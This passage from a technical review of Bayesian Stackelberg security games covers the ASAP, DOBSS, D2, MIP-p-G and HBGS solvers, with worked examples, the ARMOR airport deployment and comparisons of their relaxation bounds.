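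One easy case comes from fare evasion. Each type is interested in a single target, such as its nearest station, but can instead buy a ticket, whose payoff does not depend on where the inspectors are. The defender then needs to tell each type only about its own station, and if it can observe the types, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best policy. If each type may instead be interested in any two targets, the usual method for such large linear programs must repeatedly solve a subproblem that is NP-hard.

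## What is gained and lost by allowing only simple leader strategies?

The leader's problem is computationally hard, and one way to cope is to search a smaller set of commitments. In 2007, Paruchuri and colleagues introduced ASAP (Agent Security via Approximate Policies), which considers only commitments whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k is a whole number the user picks in advance. With k = 10, an action can have probability 0.2 or 0.3 but not 0.25.

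Such a commitment amounts to a list of k actions, with repeats allowed, from which the leader draws one at random. The list {1, 1, 2} means playing action 1 with probability 2/3 and action 2 with probability 1/3. These strategies are called k-uniform and come from the study of Nash equilibria. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses such a list, and that the list's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

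Paruchuri and colleagues wanted strategies that an organisation could write down as fractions, understand and carry out. The user can raise k for finer probabilities or lower it for simpler instructions. The researchers also expected ties to matter less. An exact optimum usually leaves some follower type indifferent between actions, but there are only finitely many k-uniform commitments, so if the payoffs are random, the chance that one of them leaves a type exactly indifferent is zero.

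In *Scalability via Sparsity in Stackelberg Security Games*, Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue for simple strategies because patrol officers make fewer mistakes with a small set of patterns, and planners can check and update such a set more easily. They limit the number of actions the leader uses but not the probabilities assigned to them. A k-uniform strategy is a list of k entries, so it also uses at most k different actions, but this limit has no effect when k = 80 and there are only a dozen patrol routes.

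### A program with one block per type

For a single follower type, the idea behind ASAP is to go through every list of k actions, work out the follower's best response to each, and keep the list that earns the leader the most. The number of lists grows quickly with k and the number of actions. With three houses, the patrol game in the experiments has six routes, which gives 3,003 lists for k = 10 and about 33 million for k = 80. With four houses it has 12 routes, which gives about 5 × 10^13 lists for k = 80.

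ASAP therefore hands the search to a solver for mixed-integer programs. Let n_i be the number of times action i appears in the list, so that x_i = n_i/k. Let q_s(j) be 1 if type s plays action j and 0 otherwise, and let a_s be the highest payoff type s can get. The problem is then:

```
maximise    Σ_s p_s Σ_i Σ_j (n_i / k) R_s(i, j) q_s(j)
subject to  Σ_i n_i = k,   n_i ∈ {0, 1, …, k}
            Σ_j q_s(j) = 1,   q_s(j) ∈ {0, 1}   for every type s
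            0 ≤ a_s − Σ_i (n_i / k) C_s(i, j) ≤ M · (1 − q_s(j))   for every s and j
```

M is a large constant. The left half of the last line makes a_s at least as high as the payoff of every action. For the action that type s plays, the right side is zero, so a_s must equal that action's payoff, and the action is a best response. For the other actions, the right side is M, so the right half of the constraint has no effect.

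Each type has its own block of constraints, and only the counts n_i link the blocks. This decomposition by type works, like the Harsanyi transformation, because the leader's payoff is a sum with one term per type. With four houses and 14 types, the transformed game would have 4^14, or about 268 million, columns, while ASAP needs 56 variables q_s(j). The problem is still hard, because those 56 variables can encode any of the 268 million assignments.

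The objective multiplies two unknowns, n_i and q_s(j), so it is not linear. ASAP replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that make the variable equal the product. It requires all N · J · S of these variables to be whole numbers between 0 and k. In the example with four houses and 14 types, that adds 672 integer variables to the 56 for q_s(j). The exact method DOBSS lets the leader's probabilities vary continuously and needs only the 56. ASAP could have used just 68 integer variables, since the products are whole whenever the 12 counts n_i are whole and each q_s(j) is 0 or 1.

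### Why a larger k need not help

In the two-target game, where the optimum is 0.5067 at x1 = 2/3, ASAP would find the following commitments.

| k | Best allowed x1 | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.5067 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 0.5067 |
| 80 | 53/80 | 0.5045 |

With k = 3 the defender can play the optimum, x1 = 2/3, exactly. With k = 10 the nearest choices are 0.6, which earns the defender 0.472, and 0.7, which earns −0.4 because it is past the border where type 1 switches to Target 2. The defender does better with x1 = 1/2 than with either. With k = 80 the closest choice below 2/3 is 0.6625.

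A larger k is guaranteed to do at least as well as a smaller one only if it is a multiple of it, because it then allows every strategy the smaller k does. Every 10-uniform strategy, for example, is also 80-uniform. Paruchuri and colleagues found that the reward rose monotonically in tests with k = 10, 30 and 80. Going from 10 to 30 or 80 could not have lowered the reward, but going from 30 to 80 could have, as it does in this game. The loss in this game is at most about 0.35/k for k of at least 2, so a large k loses little even when it is not the best choice.

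The table assumes that ties break in the leader's favour. This matters at k = 3, where type 1 is indifferent between the targets, but not at k = 80, where type 1 prefers Target 1 by 0.0125.

### The 2007 experiments

Paruchuri and colleagues tested ASAP on the patrol game, with routes that pass two houses in order. A robber who picks a house off the route always succeeds. The agent is more likely to catch a robber at the first house on the route than at the second. The researchers made the robber types by adding random amounts to a base set of payoffs, then scaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. They used three random scenarios with three houses and three with four, set k to 80, and limited each run to 30 minutes.

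With three houses, ASAP solved games with at least 20 robber types, while Multiple LPs solved games with no more than seven. With four houses, ASAP handled at least 12 types and Multiple LPs six. A third method, which looked for the Nash equilibrium with the highest reward for the agent, handled fewer types than either. ASAP's rewards were close to the optimum in the smaller games, but no method could compute the optimum for the larger ones. ASAP also earned higher rewards than the Nash equilibrium, and choosing routes uniformly at random earned the lowest.

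The value of k made little difference to the leader's reward. In the three-house games, the leader always earned at least 96 per cent as much with lists of 10 actions as with lists of 80. Small lists were usually faster, but in one scenario with 20 types, k = 10 took 1,228 seconds and k = 80 took 617.

Those 1,228 seconds are hard to justify. With three houses and k = 10 there are only 3,003 lists, and evaluating all of them against 20 types takes about 1.5 million multiplications, which a desktop computer of the time could do in a fraction of a second. The integer program is worth its overhead only when there are too many lists to evaluate them all, as with four houses and k = 80.

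### When ASAP answers that there is no solution

In 2008, Paruchuri and colleagues tested ASAP again, against DOBSS, on the same kind of patrol game with two to seven houses and one to 14 robber types. They generated 20 games for each combination. DOBSS found the true optimum, so they could measure how much ASAP lost. The average loss was 0.5 per cent with two houses, 9.1 per cent with three and 13.3 per cent with four.

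ASAP also often reported that a game had no solution. This happened in more than 12.5 per cent of games with five houses, 18 per cent with six and 20 per cent with seven. With ten or more types, the figures were 16, 29 and 25 per cent. Some of these figures are upper limits because the count includes runs that hit the time limit before finding any strategy.

These answers also explain much of the lost quality, because the researchers scored each one as zero. Two such answers among 20 games lower the average by 10 percentage points, and the total loss for three houses and six types was 10.1 per cent. With four houses and eight types, 15 per cent of the answers were "infeasible". The strategies that ASAP returned were therefore probably much better than the averages suggest, which would fit the 2007 results. On games with five to seven houses, ASAP also took on average 62 per cent longer than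 DOBSS, which always returned the exact optimum.

An answer of "infeasible" must be wrong. Every follower type has a best response to any list of k actions, such as one action repeated k times. Setting q_s(j) to 1 for that response and a_s to its payoff satisfies every constraint, as long as M is at least the largest difference between two of a type's payoffs. The payoffs in these games lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is enough.

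The paper attributes this to the randomisation constraints, which require probabilities to be multiples of 1/k. In *Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver*, a patent application that repeats the experiments, Tambe, Paruchuri and colleagues (2009) say only that these constraints "were believed" to be the cause. The constraints always leave some strategy available, so mathematically they cannot be the cause. The likelier explanation is numerical instability, in which small rounding errors in the solver's arithmetic grow large enough to change its conclusions.

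Solvers usually store numbers to about 16 digits and accept small constraint violations, often around one part in a million. A large M makes these errors matter more. If M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts 0.999999 as 1 for q_s(j), the right side of the best-response constraint is 1 instead of 0, so the constraint has no effect when payoffs are between 0 and 1. Errors can also cause the solver to classify a feasible subproblem as infeasible. If this happens on every branch, the solver reports that the whole problem is infeasible, but if it happens only on the best branch, the solver returns a worse strategy without warning.

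Such failures also occur outside ASAP. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004) gives an example on which many leading solvers of the time failed, and shows that wrong answers can occur even when all the numbers in a problem are small integers. Such errors are rare today. In the tests reported in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, the solver SCIP made the right decision in the vast majority of cases, and errors on difficult problems usually affected fewer than ten leaves. The 2008 ASAP tests used CPLEX 8.1, and ASAP might fail less often with a current solver and a small M.

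A user can at least recognise a result of "infeasible" as false, because the problem always has a feasible solution. Starting the solver from a valid strategy, such as the best commitment against the most important single type, would ensure that it always returned a strategy.

### Good strategies without a guarantee

When ASAP works as intended, the solver proves that its strategy is the best k-uniform one, but the proof does not cover strategies that are not k-uniform. Restricting the leader's choices cannot raise the maximum, so ASAP's value is a lower bound on the true optimum. Certifying the strategy's quality also requires an upper bound. In the two-target game with k = 10, ASAP returns 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.5067, but the defender cannot tell from ASAP's final answer that the optimum is not 0.9.

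This makes ASAP a heuristic, a method that often finds good answers but has no proven limit on its error. A guaranteed approximation, such as the best commitment against a single type, has a limit proved in advance for every game. A quality-bounded search instead proves a limit for the game it is solving.

It might seem that a large enough k would provide a guarantee. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, use a lemma that comes close. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the follower has J actions, then for every commitment there is a k-uniform one that gives the leader the same payoff to within ε against each follower action, where

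```
k = ln(2J) / (2ε²),   rounded up
```

For four follower actions and an error of 0.1, k is 104. The number of leader actions does not matter.

The lemma assumes the follower's action stays fixed, but the follower may respond differently to the nearby commitment. In the two-target game, rounding 2/3 to 0.67 changes the defender's payoff against each target by at most 0.007, but type 1 switches to Target 2 and the defender's utility falls from 0.5067 to −0.34. ASAP avoids this problem because it computes the followers' responses to each commitment it considers instead of rounding an optimum it has already found. However, it cannot choose a commitment from a region that contains no multiple of 1/k.

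Allowing only simple strategies can lose the leader's entire optimal payoff. In one game with two leader actions and one follower type, the follower has three actions with payoffs 0.503 − x1, 0 and x1 − 0.510, where x1 is the probability of the leader's first action. The leader gets 1 if the follower plays the middle action and 0 otherwise. The middle action is a best response only when x1 is between 0.503 and 0.510. No multiple of 1/80 lies in that interval, so ASAP with k = 80 gets 0 when the optimum is 1. With k = 51, it finds x1 = 26/51, about 0.5098, and gets 1.

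The leader in this game may be better off avoiding the optimum. Even at the middle of the interval, the follower prefers the action the leader wants by only 0.0035, so the leader would get nothing if the follower misjudged the odds slightly. ASAP is most likely to miss narrow regions, which are also where the leader depends most on the follower's precision. But a type's region can be narrow because many types divide up the space, and then the missed commitment may be worth using.

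Gan and colleagues obtain a guarantee by also searching around each k-uniform strategy. For each one, they consider all commitments that give the leader nearly the same payoff against every follower action, and choose the one that induces the follower response that is best for the leader. This commitment need not be k-uniform. Their method applies to a cautious version of the game with one follower type, in which the follower may choose any nearly optimal action and the leader prepares for the worst of them. For a fixed error, its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

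The same approach is unlikely to work with many types, because the algorithm would again have to choose among combinations of responses around each k-uniform strategy. Even guaranteeing an error of 0.04 is NP-hard, so a quasi-polynomial method for it would make every problem in NP solvable in quasi-polynomial time, which most researchers think is impossible.

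## How does a single integer program find the exact optimum?

Paruchuri and colleagues published DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, in 2008, a year after ASAP. DOBSS removes ASAP's restriction on the leader's probabilities, so the leader may use any commitment. Like ASAP, it covers all the follower types with one mixed-integer program. Solving the program to completion gives the exact optimum. If the solver stops early, its upper bound still holds for every commitment.

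### From the follower's problem to one program

The derivation starts with a single follower type and a fixed commitment x. Let q(j) be the probability that the follower plays action j. The follower then solves a small linear program:

```
maximise    Σ_j q(j) Σ_i x_i C(i, j)   over q
subject to  Σ_j q(j) = 1,   q(j) ≥ 0
```

The answer is obvious, since the follower should put all the probability on an action with the highest expected payoff. The linear program is useful because it has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here looks for the smallest number a that is at least as large as the expected payoff of every action:

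```
minimise    a
subject to  a ≥ Σ_i x_i C(i, j)   for every j
```

A general theorem states that q and a are optimal for their two programs exactly when they satisfy the constraints and

```
q(j) · (a − Σ_i x_i C(i, j)) = 0   for every j
```

This last condition, complementary slackness, means that the follower plays only actions whose payoff reaches the maximum a. The leader's problem contains the follower's problem, and these conditions replace the follower's maximisation with equations and inequalities that a solver can handle.

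Complementary slackness multiplies two unknowns, so it cannot appear in a linear program. Because some single action is always a best response, q(j) can be restricted to 0 or 1. The product can then be replaced by the same pair of inequalities as in ASAP, 0 ≤ a − Σ_i x_i C(i, j) ≤ M · (1 − q(j)), where M is a constant large enough that the right-hand inequality has no effect for actions the follower does not play.

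With several types, each type s gets its own variables q_s(j) and a_s, and the leader maximises

```
Σ_s p_s Σ_i Σ_j R_s(i, j) x_i q_s(j)
```

The products x_i q_s(j) make this objective quadratic. DOBSS replaces each one with a new variable z_s(i, j), the probability that the leader plays i while type s plays j. In a slightly tidied form, the whole program is

```
maximise    Σ_s p_s Σ_i Σ_j R_s(i, j) z_s(i, j)   over x, z, q and a
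subject to  Σ_j z_s(i, j) = x_i      for every s and i
            Σ_i z_s(i, j) = q_s(j)   for every s and j
            Σ_j q_s(j) = 1,   q_s(j) ∈ {0, 1},   z_s(i, j) ≥ 0
            0 ≤ a_s − Σ_i x_i C_s(i, j) ≤ M · (1 − q_s(j))   for every s and j
```

The replacement is exact. If type s does not play j, then q_s(j) is 0, and the second constraint forces every z_s(i, j) in column j to be 0. All the probability is then in the column for the action type s plays, where the first constraint makes the entry in each row i equal to x_i. The z variables are continuous, and only the q_s(j) must be integers.

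In the two-target game the optimal solution has x1 = 2/3, with type 1 attacking Target 1 and type 2 attacking Target 2. The z variables are

| | Type 1, Target 1 | Type 1, Target 2 | Type 2, Target 1 | Type 2, Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard Target 1** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Guard Target 2** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The objective is 0.84 × 2/3 + 0.16 × (−2/3 + 1/3), or 0.5067. The follower variables are a_1 = −1/3 and a_2 = 1/3.

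### Why separate types lose nothing

The program has the same optimum as the Harsanyi game without constructing that game, because the combined follower's payoff is largest exactly when every type maximises its own payoff. That largest payoff is the weighted sum Σ_s p_s a_s.

In the two-target game at x1 = 2/3, the combined follower gets 0.84 × (−1/3) + 0.16 × 1/3 = −0.227 from the assignment (1, 2). The assignment (2, 2) gives the same payoff because type 1 is indifferent, and the other two assignments give −0.333.

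### Why the worst case is still exponential

Each of the S follower types has J possible actions, so the variables q_s(j) can take J^S combinations of values. In the worst case, the branch-and-bound tree has on the order of J^S nodes, each with a linear program of about N · J · S variables. Multiple LPs also solves J^S linear programs, but Paruchuri and colleagues prove that DOBSS does exponentially less work. The gap arises because they run Multiple LPs on the Harsanyi game, where each program has constraints comparing one column with the J^S − 1 others.

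That comparison makes Multiple LPs look worse than it is. Its constraints separate by type, like those of DOBSS, which leaves only S · (J − 1) comparisons per program. DOBSS has no worst-case advantage over Multiple LPs in this form, and its linear programs are larger. Its practical advantage is that the solver can discard parts of the search tree, which Multiple LPs never does.

### The 2008 running times

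Paruchuri and colleagues compared the two methods on the patrol game, using a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 processor.

| Houses | DOBSS with 14 types | Multiple LPs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1 seconds | about 1,000 seconds with 14 types |
| 3 | under 10 seconds | no more than 7 types in 30 minutes |
| 4 | under 400 seconds | no more than 5 types in 30 minutes |

Some of this gap comes from the Harsanyi game. With two houses and 14 types there are 16,384 linear programs, each of which would have two variables and 14 comparisons in separated form. At one millisecond each, they would take 16 seconds instead of 1,000, still over a hundred times as long as DOBSS. With four houses and 14 types there are 268 million assignments, and solving a linear program for each at that speed would take three days. DOBSS took less than 1.5 microseconds per assignment on these games, too little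 time to solve a linear program for each, so the solver must have discarded nearly all of the tree.

DOBSS's running time still grew exponentially with the number of types. With five houses, the results stop at 12 types because almost all larger games exceeded the time limit. They stop at nine types with six houses and at eight types with seven. These limits correspond to 244 million, 10 million and 5.8 million assignments, so the number of assignments alone does not determine what DOBSS can solve. The number of patrol routes also rises from 20 with five houses to 42 with seven, which makes every linear program bigger.

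In the experiments with two and three houses, the best Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game gave the leader the same payoff as the optimal commitment, but with four houses it gave almost 8 per cent less.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

DOBSS was the core of ARMOR, the system that scheduled checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. In June 2008, when ARMOR had been in use for eight months, *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*, by Jain, Pita and colleagues, described a game with 784 leader actions and up to four attacker types with eight actions each. DOBSS solved it in about 80 seconds.

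This game has many leader actions but few types. The program has 32 integer variables and 25,088 continuous z variables, but only 4,096 assignments are possible. Eighty seconds is about 20 milliseconds per assignment, so Multiple LPs in separated form, with 784 variables and 28 comparisons per program, might have been about as fast. The airport game therefore shows that DOBSS was fast enough for daily scheduling, but it does not test how DOBSS handles many types. Jain, Pita and their co-authors named scaling up as an important challenge for larger applications.

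### What the relaxation allows

A solver can discard more or less of the tree depending on the LP relaxation, in which the q_s(j) may be fractions. In the DOBSS program that Paruchuri and colleagues published, the relaxed objective cannot exceed the leader's largest payoff, whatever the value of M. This is because the z variables for each type are non-negative and sum to 1 even after relaxation, which makes the objective a weighted average of the leader's payoffs. Yin and Tambe dismiss the relaxation because its objective "can be arbitrarily large", which would make its upper bounds meaningless, but this is not true of the published program.

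The bound can still be useless, as it is in the two-target game. Suppose the guard is at each target half the time and each type attacks each target half the time, with z_s(1, 1) = z_s(2, 2) = 1/2 and the other entries 0. The attacker then always strikes the guarded target, and the defender earns 1. Type 1 would lose 0.5 by attacking Target 2, but the constraint allows a loss of up to M/2, and M has to be at least 2 for that action. The relaxed bound is therefore exactly 1 for every valid M, which is the most the defender could earn in any case, while the true optimum is 0.5067.

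From this root, a solver that branches on type 1 obtains a bound of 0.72 if type 1 attacks Target 1 and −0.12 if he attacks Target 2. The 0.72 bound is looser than the 0.667 the leader would get if she could order type 2 to attack a particular target, because the relaxation lets type 2 attack whichever target is guarded. The solver opens the better branch, finds values of 0.5 and 0.5067 at its two leaves, and discards the other branch because its bound is below 0.5067. It has solved five linear programs, one more than Multiple LPs. If it branches on type 2 first, the bounds are 0.92 and 0.84, both above 0.5067, so it has to solve all seven programs in the tree.

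The bound can be just as poor in large games, such as the one that encodes the independent set problem for a graph of 100 vertices with three edges at each vertex. No independent set in such a graph has more than 50 vertices, so the leader's payoff is at most 0.5. If the leader plays every vertex with probability 1/100, action B gives each type a payoff 300 higher than action A does. The smallest valid M for action A is 10,001, so the relaxed program can set q_s(A) to 1 − 300/10,001, or about 0.97, for every type at once. The upper bound at the root is therefore at least 0.97, and lowering it takes many branching decisions.

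### A formulation whose bound does grow with M

Yin and Tambe's remark does apply to a close relative of DOBSS. D2, which Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced in 2009, has no z variables. It gives the leader's payoff against type s its own variable f_s, maximises Σ_s p_s f_s, and limits f_s with a second set of constraints that contain a large constant:

```
f_s ≤ Σ_i x_i R_s(i, j) + M · (1 − q_s(j))   for every s and j
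```

If q_s(j) is 1, f_s can be at most the leader's true payoff against action j. If the relaxation splits q_s between two actions, both limits rise by about M/2. In the two-target game with the same M everywhere, the relaxed bound is (M + 1)/2 when M is at least 5. With M = 1,000 it is 500.5, although no payoff in the game exceeds 1. The same is true of ERASER, a version of D2 for security games that uses the probability of guarding each target instead of that of each placement.

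Choosing M carefully greatly reduces this problem. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2019), in *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, derive the smallest valid M for each type and action. In the constraint on f_s above, this M is the most the leader could gain, over all its own actions, if the follower switched from j to another action. In the two-target game, M is 1 for Target 1 and 2 for Target 2, which lowers the relaxed bound of D2 to 1, the same as for DOBSS.

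### Ranking the formulations

Casorrán and colleagues compare D2 and DOBSS with a third program, MIP-p-G, which has no large constants at all. It keeps the z variables and replaces the constraints on a_s with

```
Σ_i z_s(i, j) C_s(i, j) ≥ Σ_i z_s(i, j) C_s(i, k)   for every s, j and k
```

When the q_s(j) are integers, this is the ordinary best-response condition. When they are fractions, it is stricter than the DOBSS constraint, because each part of a type's divided response must be a best response to the leader's actions paired with it. This excludes the solution above, in which the attacker strikes Target 1 exactly when the guard is there.

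The relaxation of MIP-p-G is the same linear program that finds the leader's best commitment when the leader can send each type its own signal. In this program, z_s(i, j) is the probability that the leader plays i and recommends j. The relaxation's value in the two-target game is therefore 0.56. HUNTER uses this relaxation for its bounds. With only one follower type, signals do not increase the leader's payoff, so the relaxation is exact and the solver does not need to branch.

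Casorrán and colleagues prove that the relaxed bound of MIP-p-G is never higher than that of DOBSS, which is never higher than that of D2, and that the feasible regions of the relaxations can differ strictly. They also compare the bounds on 270 random games with 10 to 30 actions per player and two to six types. Half of the games had payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, while in the other half a tenth of the payoffs could be as high as 100. The table gives the average distance from the root bound to the optimum, as a percentage of the optimum.

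| Formulation | Uniform payoffs | Some large payoffs | All games | Two-target game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 117.7 | 103.4 | 110.6 | 97.4 |
| DOBSS | 23.0 | 40.7 | 31.9 | 97.4 |
| MIP-p-G | 9.9 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 10.5 |

The tighter programs are larger. For 30 actions per player and six types, D2 has 222 variables, while DOBSS and MIP-p-G each have more than 5,000. MIP-p-G also has 5,220 constraints that compare follower actions. Its relaxation took the longest to solve, but the program needed the fewest nodes. On the games with uniform payoffs, DOBSS and MIP-p-G were the two most competitive programs overall. On the games with some large payoffs, MIP-p-G was fastest, DOBSS was a close second, and D2 was not competitive.

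Casorrán and colleagues also tried to shrink the programs by eliminating the variables a_s, which replaces each type's J pairs of inequalities with one inequality for every pair of actions. The solver then explored slightly fewer nodes but took longer, because each linear program had more constraints. All of these games have at most six types, so the ranking may not hold for games with dozens of types and a few actions.

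### The same comparison for security games

In a security game, the solver can often work with coverage probabilities instead of placements. With 70 targets and 35 guards, there are about 10^20 placements but only 70 coverage probabilities. ERASER is the compact form of D2, and Casorrán and colleagues derived the compact forms of SDOBSS and MIP-p-S. The additional variables in these two forms give the probability that target l has a guard while type s attacks target j, so there are J² of them per type regardless of the number of guards.

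MIP-p-S is slightly weaker than MIP-p-G because the types' fractional responses have to agree only on how often each target has a guard, not on the probability of each placement. When the q_s(j) are integers, this makes no difference, because each type has a single response and all types face the same coverage. On average, the root bound of MIP-p-S was still only 1.7 per cent above the optimum, compared with 28.8 per cent for SDOBSS and 204.8 per cent for ERASER.

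Tight bounds saved time overall only on hard games. On games with 10 to 50 targets, two to eight types and uniform payoffs, ERASER was the fastest program in 80 per cent of cases because its linear programs are so small. Casorrán and colleagues then generated 300 harder games with 30 to 70 targets and six to 12 types, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. MIP-p-S solved 95 per cent of them, SDOBSS 56 per cent and ERASER 45 per cent. The largest games have 70^12, or about 10^22, assignments. These results don't show that a general game with 70 actions and 12 types could be solved, because attackers' payoffs in these games are far more structured than those of follower types in general games.

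A compact program returns coverage probabilities, and the defender still has to find a mixture of placements that produces them. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations*, first solve the compact program and then build the mixture by adding placements one at a time. The method works whenever the constraints on coverage describe exactly the coverage that mixtures of placements can achieve, and it was faster than solving D2 over the placements directly.

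A budget can violate that condition. Suppose two targets each cost 1 to guard and the budget is 1.5. Covering both with probability 0.75 costs 1.5 on average, but the defender can afford only one target at a time, so the two probabilities can sum to at most 1. Games like this need a program with one variable per placement.

### Adding the strength of the large programs to the small ones

D2 is quick to solve at each node but has weak bounds, and MIP-p-G is the reverse. Several researchers have therefore tried to strengthen D2 with inequalities taken from MIP-p-G. In his doctoral thesis, Casorran Amilburu (2017) did this with Benders cuts. The solver takes a solution of D2's relaxation and checks whether any values of the z variables would make it valid in MIP-p-G. If none would, linear programming duality yields an inequality in D2's own variables that excludes the solution, and the solver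 adds it and solves the relaxation again. He added these cuts before branching, and solved general and security games that were too large for earlier methods.

*Benders Decomposition based algorithms for general and security stackelberg games* (Arriagada Fritz, 2021) compared four variants of this approach for each kind of game. The variants differed in whether the solver added cuts only at the root or throughout the tree, and in how it chose among possible cuts. The best variant on every set of games added cuts only at the root and used stabilisation, which limits how much the solution changes from one step to the next as cuts accumulate.

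A cheaper way is to write down some of the inequalities in advance. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, replace the D2 constraint on f_s with

```
f_s ≤ Σ_i x_i R_s(i, j) + Σ_{k ≠ j} q_s(k) · max_i (R_s(i, k) − R_s(i, j))
```

The old constraint multiplies 1 − q_s(j) by a single constant, which must be large enough for the most favourable alternative to j. The new constraint gives each alternative k its own constant, weighted by q_s(k), so it is at least as tight. The same change strengthens the constraint on the follower's payoff. With only two follower actions, j has one alternative and the new constraints are the same as the old ones, so they do not help in the two-target game.

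Casorrán and colleagues had already derived the inequality for the leader's payoff in 2019, as a step in their proof that DOBSS is at least as tight as D2. Adding the inequality to D2 therefore gives it part of the strength of DOBSS without the z variables, which is useful when the leader has too many actions to list.

In that case the solver can use branch and price. It starts with a few placements and solves the relaxation, then searches for a placement that would improve the solution. It adds that placement as a new variable and repeats until no placement helps, then branches on the q_s(j). With a budget, finding a new placement is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit.

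Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues tested this on budget games with 20 to 40 targets and two to six attacker types, with a time limit of one hour. The strengthened program solved 98 per cent of the games and D2 about 90 per cent. On the games solved within the hour, the strengthened program took 18.7 per cent of D2's time and generated about half as many placements. It solved 90 per cent of the games in less than 450 seconds, compared with 2,480 for D2. The inequalities for the defender's payoff helped more than those for the attacker's.

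They also compared a version with further inequalities against a Benders method for D2 that followed Arriagada Fritz's methodology. On games with 10 or 15 targets, their program solved every game in under 105 seconds, while the Benders method solved 80 per cent of them in that time. The games were small because the Benders method had to list every feasible placement first. The journal version, *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025), also reports that the new program used less memory than the standard one.

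DOBSS remains the usual starting point for new variants. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) considers attacks whose varying intensity changes which actions the attacker can take. DOBSS does not fit this setting because it assumes a fixed set of follower actions. The defender knows only how likely each intensity is, so intensity plays much the same role as a type. Like DOBSS, the new program starts with the attacker's problem nested inside the defender's and reduces the two to a single mixed-integer linear program. It has one binary variable per target for each intensity.

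## How can games with fewer types bound the full game?

DOBSS and its relatives get their upper bounds from LP relaxations. HBGS (Hierarchical Bayesian solver for General Stackelberg games), which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2011, gets them from games with fewer follower types. A game against one or two types is much easier to solve than the full game, and its solution gives an upper bound on the leader's payoff in the full game. HBGS solves many of these small games first and uses the results to skip most of the J^S linear programs that Multiple LPs would solve.

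### A tree of restricted games

A restricted game has the same leader actions and payoffs as the full game but only some of the follower types. HBGS rescales the probabilities of these types to sum to 1. If a group G of types has total probability P_G, a type s in G has probability p_s / P_G in the restricted game.

The algorithm first divides the types into groups, with each type in exactly one group. Any such division gives a correct algorithm, and Jain and colleagues tested two. HBGS-D places a single-type game for each type directly below the full game, giving a tree of depth one. HBGS-F repeatedly halves the set of types until each group has one type, giving a full binary tree. With four types, HBGS-F solves the four single-type games, then a game with types 1 and 2 and another with types 3 and 4, and finally the full game.

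Solving each restricted game produces a list of the assignments that may still be feasible for its own types, with an upper bound on the leader's payoff for each. To solve the parent game, the algorithm combines its children's lists and searches the combinations by branch and bound. At each leaf of this search, it solves the same linear program as Multiple LPs.

The small games are cheap because they have few assignments. With eight types and five follower actions, the binary tree looks like this.

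| Types in the game | Number of games | Assignments per game | Linear programs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 1 | 390,625 | 390,625 |

All the restricted games together need at most 1,390 linear programs, or 0.36 per cent of the number in the full game. They reduce the total number solved if they let the search skip more programs than they add.

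### Actions that no commitment can induce

Some follower actions are never a best response. The simplest case is an action that gives a type a lower payoff than some other action, whatever the leader does. The first theorem in the HBGS paper shows that if action k is never a best response for type s when s is the only type, then every assignment in the full game in which s plays k is infeasible.

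Suppose that some assignment in which type s plays k were feasible. Then some commitment x would make every type's assigned action a best response, including k for type s. Type s's expected payoffs do not depend on the other types, so k would also be a best response to x in the game against type s alone. This contradicts the assumption that no commitment makes k a best response for type s.

The same argument works for groups of types. If no commitment can induce a certain pair of actions from types 1 and 2, every assignment that contains this pair is infeasible, however many other types there are. The reductions multiply across types. In an example from Jain and colleagues with five types and ten actions each, ruling out two infeasible actions per type cuts the number of assignments from 100,000 to 32,768.

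The converse is false because each action in an assignment can be feasible for its own type while the combination is infeasible. In the two-target game, some commitment sends type 1 to Target 2 and another sends type 2 to Target 1, but none does both, so the single-type games don't rule out any assignments.

### Adding up the single-type bounds

Let B_s(k) be the most the leader can earn against type s alone when type s plays k, and let V(j) be the most it can earn in the full game from assignment j. The second theorem is

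```
V(j) ≤ Σ_s p_s B_s(j_s)
```

If a commitment x makes j_s a best response for every type s, then x satisfies the constraints of each linear program that defines B_s(j_s). The leader's expected payoff from type s is therefore at most B_s(j_s). Multiplying by p_s and adding over the types gives the result.

The proof requires x to induce the assigned actions. Jain and colleagues state the inequality for every commitment, which is false. In the two-target game, the defender can earn at most 2/3 against type 1 with a commitment that induces him to attack Target 1. A defender who always guards Target 1 would earn 1 from such an attack, but type 1 would then attack Target 2. The error is harmless because the leaf's linear program excludes commitments that don't induce the assigned actions.

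The bound is the payoff of a leader who learns the follower's type before committing and must still induce the listed actions. It equals the true value only if a single commitment is optimal against every type. The more the leader's best commitments differ across types, the looser the bound becomes.

For a division into groups, the bound becomes

```
V(j) ≤ Σ_G P_G B_G(j_G)
```

where j_G is the part of the assignment that concerns group G and B_G is the bound from that group's restricted game. If HBGS has solved the linear program for j_G, the group's term is never larger than the sum of its members' single-type terms. A game with two types already takes into account that the leader must use the same commitment against both.

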